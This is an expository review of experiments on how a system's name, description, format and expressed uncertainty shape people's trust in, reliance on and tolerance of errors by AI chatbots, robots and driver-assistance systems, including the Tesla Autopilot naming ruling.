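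The rules for shop scales reflect the opposite preference. They limit the error on every weighing, so a scale that behaved like forecaster B could easily fail inspection. People who judged a chatbot as an instrument might therefore prefer consistency to a chance of perfection. Dietvorst and Bharti did not test this, because their participants compared forecasters and never saw the same numbers presented as instrument readings.

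People can also forgive an algorithm if its errors are small enough. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a summary of MIT research, reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's error became larger. Aversion appeared when the AI's error was larger than the error people expected from a human, not merely when the AI did worse than they had expected it to.

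On this account, someone who expects an AI's forecast to be off by 2 and a human's to be off by 5 will be disappointed if the AI is off by 4 but will keep using it. If the AI is off by 6, they will turn to the human. This suggests that people compare an AI with the available alternative, and it counts against the idea that people abandon AI mainly because they expect machines to be perfect. However, both experiments involved statistical forecasts, where nobody can be right every time, and people may be less forgiving of errors about a fact they could look up.

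### Errors in generative AI

Most of the older experiments used aids that sounded an alarm, chose between two answers or produced a number. Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors also put people off generative AI, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 American participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complicated. They then saw a summary of the results, so they knew the error rate.

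Next, participants said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and used the tool. A person who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so the average bids can be compared with the success rates people had seen.

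| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Success rate seen | Bid that would match it | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but the drop was small. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. If most people believed that one error meant the tool was broken, the average bid should have been close to zero in every row. The bids were lower than the success rates would justify, but that does not prove an aversion to AI. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could, and many people dislike gambling even when the odds are good.

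Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on difficult ones (average bids of 23 and 25 cents). This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate if it fails at something easy. A person who fails at easy tasks will probably fail at hard ones too, but that isn't true of generative AI, which can summarise a long report and then miscount the letters in a word. Participants may have learned not to judge it by human standards. They may also have paid more attention to the summary of its success rate than to which diagrams it got wrong.

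People also distinguish between kinds of chatbot error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made one of three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, cited an article that did not exist, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants chose between a bare apology, one that explained the mistake and one that expressed sympathy.

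Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they preferred sympathetic ones after the biased career advice. They considered the invented article a serious error, but had no clear favourite among the apologies for it. This may be because sympathy suits a bad advisor and an explanation suits a faulty instrument, but neither makes up for a reference that doesn't exist. The study can't confirm this, because participants didn't say what kind of tool they took the chatbot to be. It also doesn't show which mistakes people would tolerate most often, because the woman in the conversations noticed every error and the chatbot corrected each one.

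### When people notice a robot's mistake

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of robot failure in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

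| What people saw in the first video | Average change in the next bet |
|---|---|
| The robot pushes the bottle and fails to pick it up | −3.40 |
| The robot freezes before reaching the bottle | −2.46 |
| The robot puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| The robot throws away a stapler | −0.67 |
| The robot throws away a reusable flask | +0.19 |
| The robot throws away the bottle | +1.31 |

The robot failed at its task in every row except the last, but people lost more confidence when it fumbled or froze than when it smoothly did the wrong thing. The evidence for this difference is weak. Each group had only about 30 people, and the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.034 before, 0.068 after). People regained their confidence after watching the robot succeed, whichever failure they had seen.

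The flask result can be explained by the fact that 42 per cent of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded. Throwing away somebody's flask is arguably worse than failing to pick up a bottle, but it looks more competent. People may likewise think a chatbot has succeeded when it gives a fluent answer to a slightly different question. If a user asks about a child's dose, gets the correct dose for an adult and doesn't notice the switch, they will trust the chatbot at least as much next time.

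## Experiments that change only the name or the described role

Researchers can also keep the machine the same and change only what they tell people about it. Cars suit this kind of study because manufacturers sell similar technology under very different names.

### Names for driver assistance

Many cars have Level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering at the same time but still needs a driver who watches the road and can take over at any moment. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, who each answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems. They heard only the systems' names, without the makers or any description.

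IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 per cent of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

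About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But some respondents probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's system and answered from what they had read or seen about it, so the survey measured the name's reputation as well as its meaning.

The name "Super Cruise" may instead have led people to underestimate the system. It was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet at most a third of people thought that letting go was safe.

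### One car with two descriptions

The survey measured beliefs without having anyone drive. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise on a real motorway. None of them had driven a car with a Level 2 system before, and the researchers covered the car's logos.

In Singer and Jenness's experiment, half the drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its capabilities and how much work it saved, while the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both versions gave the same safety information and nothing false, but the presentation differed a great deal. The AutonoDrive video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its narrator hurried through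 the limitations in a flat voice. Some people had a demonstration drive instead, in which the researcher vouched for AutonoDrive's reliability. Because the name and the presentation changed together, Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the name.

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 people knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, but they differed in what they thought the car could do. The researchers described eight situations that could lead to a collision, such as a deer walking towards the road, and asked whether the system would avoid a collision without the driver's help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight, although the car probably would not have done enough in most of them. That group was also more confident in 7 of 18 situations that tested ordinary control of speed and steering.

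After about 31 miles of driving, the groups differed significantly in only 3 of the 8 collision situations and 5 of the 18 others. The gap had narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, while the AutonoDrive group's answers about collisions had not changed significantly. For example, the share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if its set speed was too high rose from 27 to 62 per cent. An uneventful drive seems to have made people trust the car even in situations they had not encountered.

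| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not detect vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not detect vehicles behind the car | 89% | 69% |
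| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

The system allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the first two rows show confidence but not necessarily overreliance. A better test of overreliance came when the car reached the end of the system's mapped area and the system handed back control without advance notice. Singer and Jenness considered a response too slow if it took more than 4 seconds, and by that standard drivers given the two descriptions did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.22).

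*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the experiment, reports that 23 per cent of AutonoDrive drivers took more than 5 seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6 per cent of the other group. It omits that the groups did not differ significantly at 4 seconds. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the experiment can't show how long they would have taken without prompting.

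The way people learned about the system affected their driving at least as much as the description did. People who had a demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who watched a video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to take back control within 4 seconds. Yet the type of training had little effect on what people believed the system could do, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed most of its effect.

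Singer and Jenness suggest that branding can influence even people who recognise that it is misleading, since 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group thought the name was exaggerated and the group still overestimated the system. They may be right, but the group's average does not show whether those 42 per cent made the same mistakes as the others.

A German driving simulator study gives clearer evidence of danger. According to Singer and Jenness, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a more advanced system, which lets drivers look away until it signals them to take over. Those given the trust-raising material responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. Here too, the two versions of the material differed in much more than the system's name.

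### The ruling against Tesla

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

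The California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. By 17 February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

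The DMV objected both to the names and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A finding that marketing is misleading does not measure how many drivers it misled or what they did as a result. Tesla's records of how often drivers let go of the wheel might help, if someone compared new customers from before the name change with new customers from after it. Existing owners already know the system as Autopilot, so a new name may not affect them much.

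### Whether modest descriptions make errors easier to forgive

A company that wants patient users might describe its chatbot modestly, but two psychological theories make opposite predictions about whether this would work. According to assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expect to see, so praising a system should improve their opinion of it. According to contrast theory, people judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got, so praise should lower their opinion of it.

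Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these predictions with a travel chatbot that was secretly a person. They told each participant that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, or gave no comparison. The person typing the replies did not know which description a participant had read. The 140 people in the analysis chose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal, then rated the bot. In a survey, another 80 people each read one of the four descriptions without using the bot.

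| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to help and cooperate with it, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying and using it, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |
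| Willingness to cooperate with it and tolerate its errors, from the description alone | 1.58 | 2.80 |

People's ratings after chatting with the bot support contrast theory. Whether the description suggested high or low competence accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in their willingness to keep using the bot. A second experiment, with 120 people, compared five descriptions ranging from "toddler" to "trained professional". Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional, but ratings for the three descriptions in between ("middle schooler", "young student" and "recent graduate") did not differ significantly from those for the professional. Describing a bot as slightly less competent may therefore not make people more willing to keep using it, and few companies would want to describe their product as a toddler.

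Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent. The experiments don't really test this, because the number of mistakes never varied. The bot performed as well as a trained person, and its most obvious failing was saying that it lacked some information. People may also have rated the bot relative to what they expected of it, as they might call a four-year-old's drawing excellent.

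Only the last row of the table covers tolerance for errors, and its result is the opposite of the other rows'. People who had only read a description of the AI gave lower ratings to one described as a toddler than to one described as a professional. Those ratings average willingness to cooperate with the AI and willingness to tolerate its errors, so the effect on tolerance alone is unclear. But people may well give a "professional" AI the benefit of the doubt until they see it fail.

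A robot experiment addresses the question more directly, because the robot made errors under both descriptions. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues described a mobile robot to 35 people as either more or less capable, then had them hang a banner with it. After working with the robot, people with low expectations thought it more reliable than before and trusted it more. People with high expectations thought it less reliable, though their trust did not change. The low-expectation group's trust also recovered more after the robot's first error.

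These changes could come from learning rather than forgiveness. Suppose one group rates a robot's reliability as 3 out of 7 before meeting it and another rates it as 5. If both groups rate it 4 after seeing the same errors, the first group's rating has risen and the second's has fallen, even though they now agree about the robot. The stronger recovery after the first error looks more like forgiveness, but a result from only 35 people is weak evidence.

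The harm from overselling a system can outlast the false expectations. Singer and Jenness summarise a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read about a cruise control that adjusts its speed to the traffic. One group read an accurate description, another read one that left out problems, and the third read one that added problems that did not exist. Over three drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. Trust generally rose in the groups that had read the accurate description or the one with added problems. It fell in the group whose description left out problems, and that group ended up trusting the system least.

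So an accurate description may be better than a modest one. In Beggiato and Krems's study, the accurate description produced more trust at the start than the negative one did, and trust still grew with use. A modest description can also persuade fewer people to try a system, which experiments tend to hide because researchers ask everyone to use it. Suppose a modest description persuades 20 people in 100 to try a chatbot, and 80 per cent of them keep it, while a boastful one persuades 60, and 60 per cent keep it. The modest description leaves 16 users and the boastful one 36, even though people who try the modestly described chatbot are more likely to keep it.

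A description that discourages the nurse from using the chatbot protects patients if the chatbot gets doses wrong too often. If the chatbot is more accurate than the nurse's memory, the same description is another cause of underreliance.

### Motives and roles

A description can also change what people think a chatbot is for, even if it includes nothing about how well the chatbot works. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told people that a mental health support chatbot was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. About 300 people took part, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*. Those who believed the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed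 better. This fits Lee and See's account, in which a system's purpose is one of the grounds for trusting it.

Half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used ELIZA, a much older program that follows simple rules. The statements about motives affected people's experience of the GPT-3 chatbot but not of ELIZA. The researchers' explanation is that people who expected a caring chatbot wrote to it more warmly, and GPT-3 replied more warmly in turn.

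Framing a system differently is supposed to leave its outputs unchanged. But if a chatbot adapts to its user, a new description can change the conversation, so people who rate it differently may have received different answers. Khadpe and colleagues compared the words used in their chats to check for this and found no significant differences in language between the groups. People did write more to bots with warmer descriptions (101 words on average, compared with 82).

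In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave everyone answers written in advance. They showed three groups different videos, each less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained which tasks they suit, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. A fourth group saw no video.

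In the first study, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, and the others gave 2.40. But the tool group trusted the models' answers more than the companion group did (4.77 against 4.31), so thinking that a chatbot has a richer mind doesn't seem to mean trusting it more.

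The second study tested whether the videos affected reliance. A new group of 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question had two possible answers and came with a reply from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving there was possible and then that the area had banned it.

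People in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74 and 77 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. The tool video had raised trust compared with the companion video, but it did not raise reliance. A small effect on reliance remains possible, since each group's figure was uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen it agreed with 57 per cent of these replies, compared with roughly 64 per cent in the other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine might help people stay vigilant. They had planned to test whether the videos' effect depended on contradictions, so this is more than a chance finding among many comparisons.

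The extra caution may not have improved people's answers. Half of the self-contradictory replies reached the right conclusion, and rejecting a right answer to a two-option question means choosing the wrong one. If people who saw the machine video rejected right and wrong replies equally often, their accuracy did not improve. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error than it was in this study. Theta also gave no sources, so the study measured reliance but not verification.

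None of the three videos presented language models as a reference work or an advisor. The machine video somewhat resembled a description of an instrument, but it explained how language models work and gave no accuracy figure. That explanation, rather than the word "machine", may have made people notice contradictions.

### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

Researchers have to call a system something even when they don't intend to test the name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) collected ten terms that earlier studies had used for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "decision support system", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Each of 397 people saw one of these terms and rated how complex, familiar, controllable and competent the system seemed. They also judged how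 well it would do compared with a human on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

In a second study, the researchers repeated an experiment by Lee using different names for the system. Lee had found that people considered an "algorithm" less fair than a human manager, and trusted it less, when it hired or evaluated staff, but saw less difference when it assigned or scheduled work. Across their two studies, the researchers found that the name affected some perceptions of the system, such as its complexity, and some evaluations of it, such as trust.

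This complicates the research on algorithm aversion, because studies describe the system in different ways. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants about a "sophisticated" statistical model, while other researchers have written "computer", "algorithm" or "robot". If one experiment finds that people avoid an algorithm's advice and another finds that they prefer it, part of the disagreement could come from the wording. Still, comparing a system with a human doesn't show how many errors people expect from it. Someone could expect a "robot" and an "algorithm" to be equally good at hiring staff and still expect both to choose badly half the time.

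### Search personas

Scientific American's account of the motives experiment mentions that developers could also limit overreliance by making a chatbot answer plainly, as a search engine does, without calling itself "I" or "me". The experiment did not test this, and the effect could go either way. People who are used to opening links in a search engine might be more likely to look at the chatbot's sources, but people who see a search engine as a reference work might assume the answers have already been checked.

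To find out, researchers could give everyone the same answers and links, change only the persona, and count how often people opened the sources.

### Disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The driving studies suggest that people can accept this kind of warning and still misjudge what a system can do. Almost everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment understood the general instruction to stay alert. All the training material also said that the system could not detect vehicles beside the car, but 56 per cent of the AutonoDrive group got this wrong after the drive, compared with 16 per cent of the DriveAssist group, whose material had emphasised it more. People seem to easily miss a limitation that is mentioned only in passing in otherwise encouraging material.

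People may also forget warnings that their experience doesn't confirm. Singer and Jenness cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. The drivers tended to forget the limitations they had learned in training unless they encountered them while driving. Similarly, in the spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only been warned that the alarm could fail did not notice in time when it first missed a fault, while most of those who had seen it fail did.

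Tesla's manual calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but IIHS describes fatal crashes in which investigators found that the system was on and had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These cases show that a warning in a manual doesn't reach or persuade every driver, but not how many crashes the warning prevented.

A chatbot's disclaimer is much vaguer than these warnings, but it has the advantage that users can see it every time they ask a question. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with an impressive description could lower expectations soon after a conversation begins by saying that it is still learning and asking for patience. They did not test this, and it might make people more patient with errors without making them check its answers more.

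Users can believe a disclaimer and still not change what they do. In the example of the library's opening hours, checking is worthwhile only if the user expects more than 2.5 per cent of answers to be wrong. A disclaimer that raises their estimate from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the number of errors they expect but still gives them no reason to check. "Can make mistakes" gives no error rate, so users have to estimate one themselves, perhaps from the kind of tool they take the chatbot to be. Stating a rate would not always make people more careful. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on it.

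They also cite several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced reliance. A warning attached to a doubtful answer can show people where to look for errors, which a standing notice can't do. Suppose someone asks about library hours 100 times and gets 5 wrong answers, each of which would waste 50 minutes. As before, a check takes one minute and catches four in five errors. The chatbot marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones.

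| What the user does | Checks | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 250 minutes |
| Checks every answer | 100 | 150 minutes |
| Checks only the marked answers | 20 | 110 minutes |

The marks help only if marked answers are more likely to be wrong than unmarked ones. If the 20 marked answers contained just 1 of the 5 errors, a user who checked only those would still lose 230 minutes and would do better to check everything.

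## Experiments that present the same text as an encyclopaedia entry or a conversation

A page's layout can suggest what kind of tool someone is using, even without a name or description. Most people recognise an encyclopaedia entry or a chat window at a glance, so researchers have presented the same text in both formats to test whether people believe it more in one than the other.

### An encyclopaedia, a chatbot and a voice assistant

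In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the UK and registered their predictions in advance. Three groups received the same short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the Titanic. One group read the answers as encyclopaedia pages, another watched videos of a chatbot typing them out, and a third watched videos of a voice assistant speaking them.

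Half of the answers each person saw were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. People could spot some of these without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises, but said that this would keep the wolf from noticing them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. A group that rated accurate answers much higher than faulty ones was good at telling them apart.

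| Formats compared | Experiment 1 (556 people) | Experiment 2 (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia and voice assistant | Wider gap for the encyclopaedia (*p* < 0.001) | Wider gap for the encyclopaedia (*p* = 0.008) |
| Encyclopaedia and chatbot | No significant difference (*p* = 0.212) | Wider gap for the encyclopaedia (*p* = 0.029) |
| Chatbot and voice assistant | Wider gap for the chatbot (*p* = 0.02) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.665) |

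In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones when they heard them than when they read them in an encyclopaedia. The evidence for a chatbot effect is weaker, because the chatbot group did significantly worse than the encyclopaedia group only in the second experiment. That experiment left out two of the original six questions, including one about the number of bones in the body, for which the chatbot and voice groups had rated the faulty answer slightly above the accurate one. But the chatbot's effect may not have changed between experiments, since a result can easily be significant in one and not in another by chance.

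Anderl and colleagues think two things explain the results. People can reread text but usually hear speech only once, and a conversation may make them presume that the other party is truthful. A chatbot's replies can be reread but still feel like conversation, which would put the chatbot between the encyclopaedia and the voice assistant. People did feel more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they saw the chatbot (3.7 out of 7 in the first experiment) or the voice assistant (3.4) than when they saw the encyclopaedia (2.5). However, adjusting for this feeling and the other measured reactions did not noticeably shrink the difference in belief between the encyclopaedia and the two conversational formats, so the explanation remains unproven.

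In the second experiment, half the participants saw the real brands (Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa) and half saw generic versions. The brands had no detectable effect on how credible people found the answers or how well they spotted the faulty ones. Product names seemed to matter more for driver assistance, but people in that telephone survey had only the name to judge by. In this experiment, the generic encyclopaedia still looked like an encyclopaedia, so the result shows only that a famous name added little to what people could already see.

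### Why people might trust encyclopaedias but believe them less

In both experiments, people said they generally trusted information from encyclopaedias most, with no significant difference between chatbots and voice assistants. Yet they rated the same answers as less credible in an encyclopaedia than in the two conversational formats combined, mostly because they gave the faulty answers lower ratings.

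This does not fit well with the idea that a category works by setting how many errors people expect. People who trust encyclopaedias should expect few errors in an entry and so be more inclined to believe it. The category might instead set how many errors people tolerate. If an encyclopaedia is supposed to be right, readers may hold a self-contradictory sentence against an entry more than they would against a chatbot's reply.

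But the encyclopaedia layout may just make errors easier to see, because a still page lets people read at their own speed, while a chatbot's text appears a few words at a time. If so, the difference wouldn't depend on what kind of tool people thought they were using. People reported about the same mental effort for all three formats, which gives no sign that they deliberately read the encyclopaedia more critically, although they may have judged their own effort poorly.

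People's general trust in an encyclopaedia may also have little to do with whether they think a particular entry is right. In Penn State's *Q&A*, researchers describe a very small focus-group study in which people trusted Wikipedia because they thought that, since anyone can edit it, somebody would correct the mistakes. They could believe this and still expect mistakes in the current version. People who call encyclopaedias trustworthy may therefore be thinking more of how errors get corrected than of how accurate the entries are.

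### Why another experiment found no difference

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people texts on four subjects, including Canada and malware, laid out like Wikipedia, like ChatGPT or as plain text. The layout had no significant effect on how competent, trustworthy, clear or engaging people found the texts, or on how long they took to read them. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts.

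ChatGPT wrote half of these texts, and the other half came from Wikipedia. People found ChatGPT's texts clearer and read them faster, but did not consider them more trustworthy. This is weak evidence against the idea that polished writing alone makes people believe a text.

Either of two differences between the studies could explain why Huschens and colleagues found no effect. They checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so readers had no obvious errors to miss. They also used still images, whereas the chatbot in the other study typed out its replies.

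*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), a Polish study, helps to choose between these explanations because it used still images but included false claims. Its 405 participants each saw four health claims in one format and rated their credibility from 1 to 5. The two true claims were that a warm foot bath can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. One false claim promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other was that 80 per cent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

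| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People rated the chatbot and the forum higher than the article when the claims were false, but the format made no significant difference when they were true, which matches the result of Huschens and colleagues. The presence of errors therefore explains the conflicting results better than the moving text does.

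The forum's result also suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI. However, the forum post's username suggested expertise in health, and the article had a photograph, so the formats differed in more than their conversational style. The experiment also used an online article rather than an encyclopaedia entry, and its two false claims are too few to represent health misinformation in general.

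People who used language models more often were no more sceptical of the chatbot's false claims. In every format, though, the average rating for false claims was below the midpoint of 3, so participants leaned towards disbelieving them. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero excluded 49 people, about one in nine of those who had passed the other checks, because they could not correctly say which format they had seen. A layout probably has less influence on people who barely notice it, so the effect on ordinary readers may be smaller than the study found.

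### Believing a text and tolerating its errors

A credibility rating doesn't show whether someone missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind. Suppose 100 people read a faulty encyclopaedia entry. Sixty notice the error and rate the entry 2 out of 5, while 40 miss it and rate it 4, so the average is 2.8. Another 100 people read the same text as a chatbot's reply and give it an average of 3.2. If those who missed the error again gave a 4, there could be two explanations. Perhaps only 40 people noticed the error and they also gave a 2, or perhaps 60 noticed it but were more forgiving and gave about 2.7 on average.

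In the first case, the chatbot format makes people miss errors they would not have accepted if they had noticed them, and in the second, it makes them tolerate a higher error rate. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking people to mark each error they find before rating the text, but none of these three studies did so. The results therefore show that a conversational format can make faulty text more believable, but not that people accept more errors from a chatbot than from an encyclopaedia.

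People in these studies also read or listened without choosing the questions, asking for clarification or acting on the answers. Anderl and colleagues argue that the effect of conversation would probably be stronger in a real exchange. That is plausible, but people with a real problem have more reason to notice that an answer makes no sense.

The same researchers excluded 94 people, about 7 per cent of those they recruited, for looking up facts during the experiments. This kept outside information from affecting the ratings, but it also removed the people most inclined to check answers. The share who looked things up did not differ significantly between the formats.

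### AI search and ordinary search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used both a label and a layout to change what people thought they were reading. They took answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, from the AI summaries in Google's search results. In a sample of 4,927 Americans, one group read them as AI answers, while another read the same text laid out like an ordinary search result and labelled as not created by AI.

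On average, people trusted the text less when it was presented as an AI answer, and were less willing to share it with a friend. The trust result was less robust than the sharing result when Li and Aral retested both by randomly reshuffling the groups. The AI answers were blocks of text on a search page and bore little resemblance to a conversation, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that people believe chatbots more. An "AI" label could make people more suspicious even if a chat window makes them less critical.

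In the laboratory study *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people researched health questions with both ChatGPT and Google, and could rephrase their questions and ask more until they were satisfied. They trusted the information from ChatGPT slightly more (4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.77), but were no more inclined to use it for health questions in future. The two tools gave different information, so ChatGPT may have been rated higher because its answers were better.

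In interviews, people said a clear structure made ChatGPT's answers seem reliable. Words like "maybe" and "I'm not sure" lowered their trust, but so did too much confidence. One participant distrusted an answer that was too sure about cause and effect, because health questions are "never so straightforward".

### When the answer admits doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affect people's decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right about four of the eight questions. Half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" for some people, and with a more impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems" for others.

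| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers with no doubt expressed | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |

(People who saw no AI answers could still agree with the AI by reaching the same conclusion on their own.)

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People relied far too much on answers that expressed no doubt. When these answers were wrong, only 33 per cent of the people who saw them got the question right, compared with 65 per cent of those who had no AI.

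The phrases did not tell people which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random. They helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra suspicion was useful. In the group that saw first-person doubt, a doubtful phrase went with an increase in accuracy of about 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and a fall of 3.0 points when it was right. Random doubt therefore helps on average only if

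*8.4 × error rate > 3.0 × (1 − error rate)*

which means an error rate above about 26 per cent. The same calculation for impersonal doubt gives 43 per cent. These thresholds are rough, but if a chatbot got only 5 answers in 100 wrong, random doubt would mostly cause underreliance.

The way an AI words its doubt may also affect what kind of tool it seems to be. "It's not clear" sounds like a reference work describing the state of knowledge, while "I'm not sure" sounds like an advisor admitting ignorance. People's explanations for the doubt partly fit this idea. Of those who saw first-person doubt, 21 per cent put it down to the system's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw impersonal doubt. The second group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

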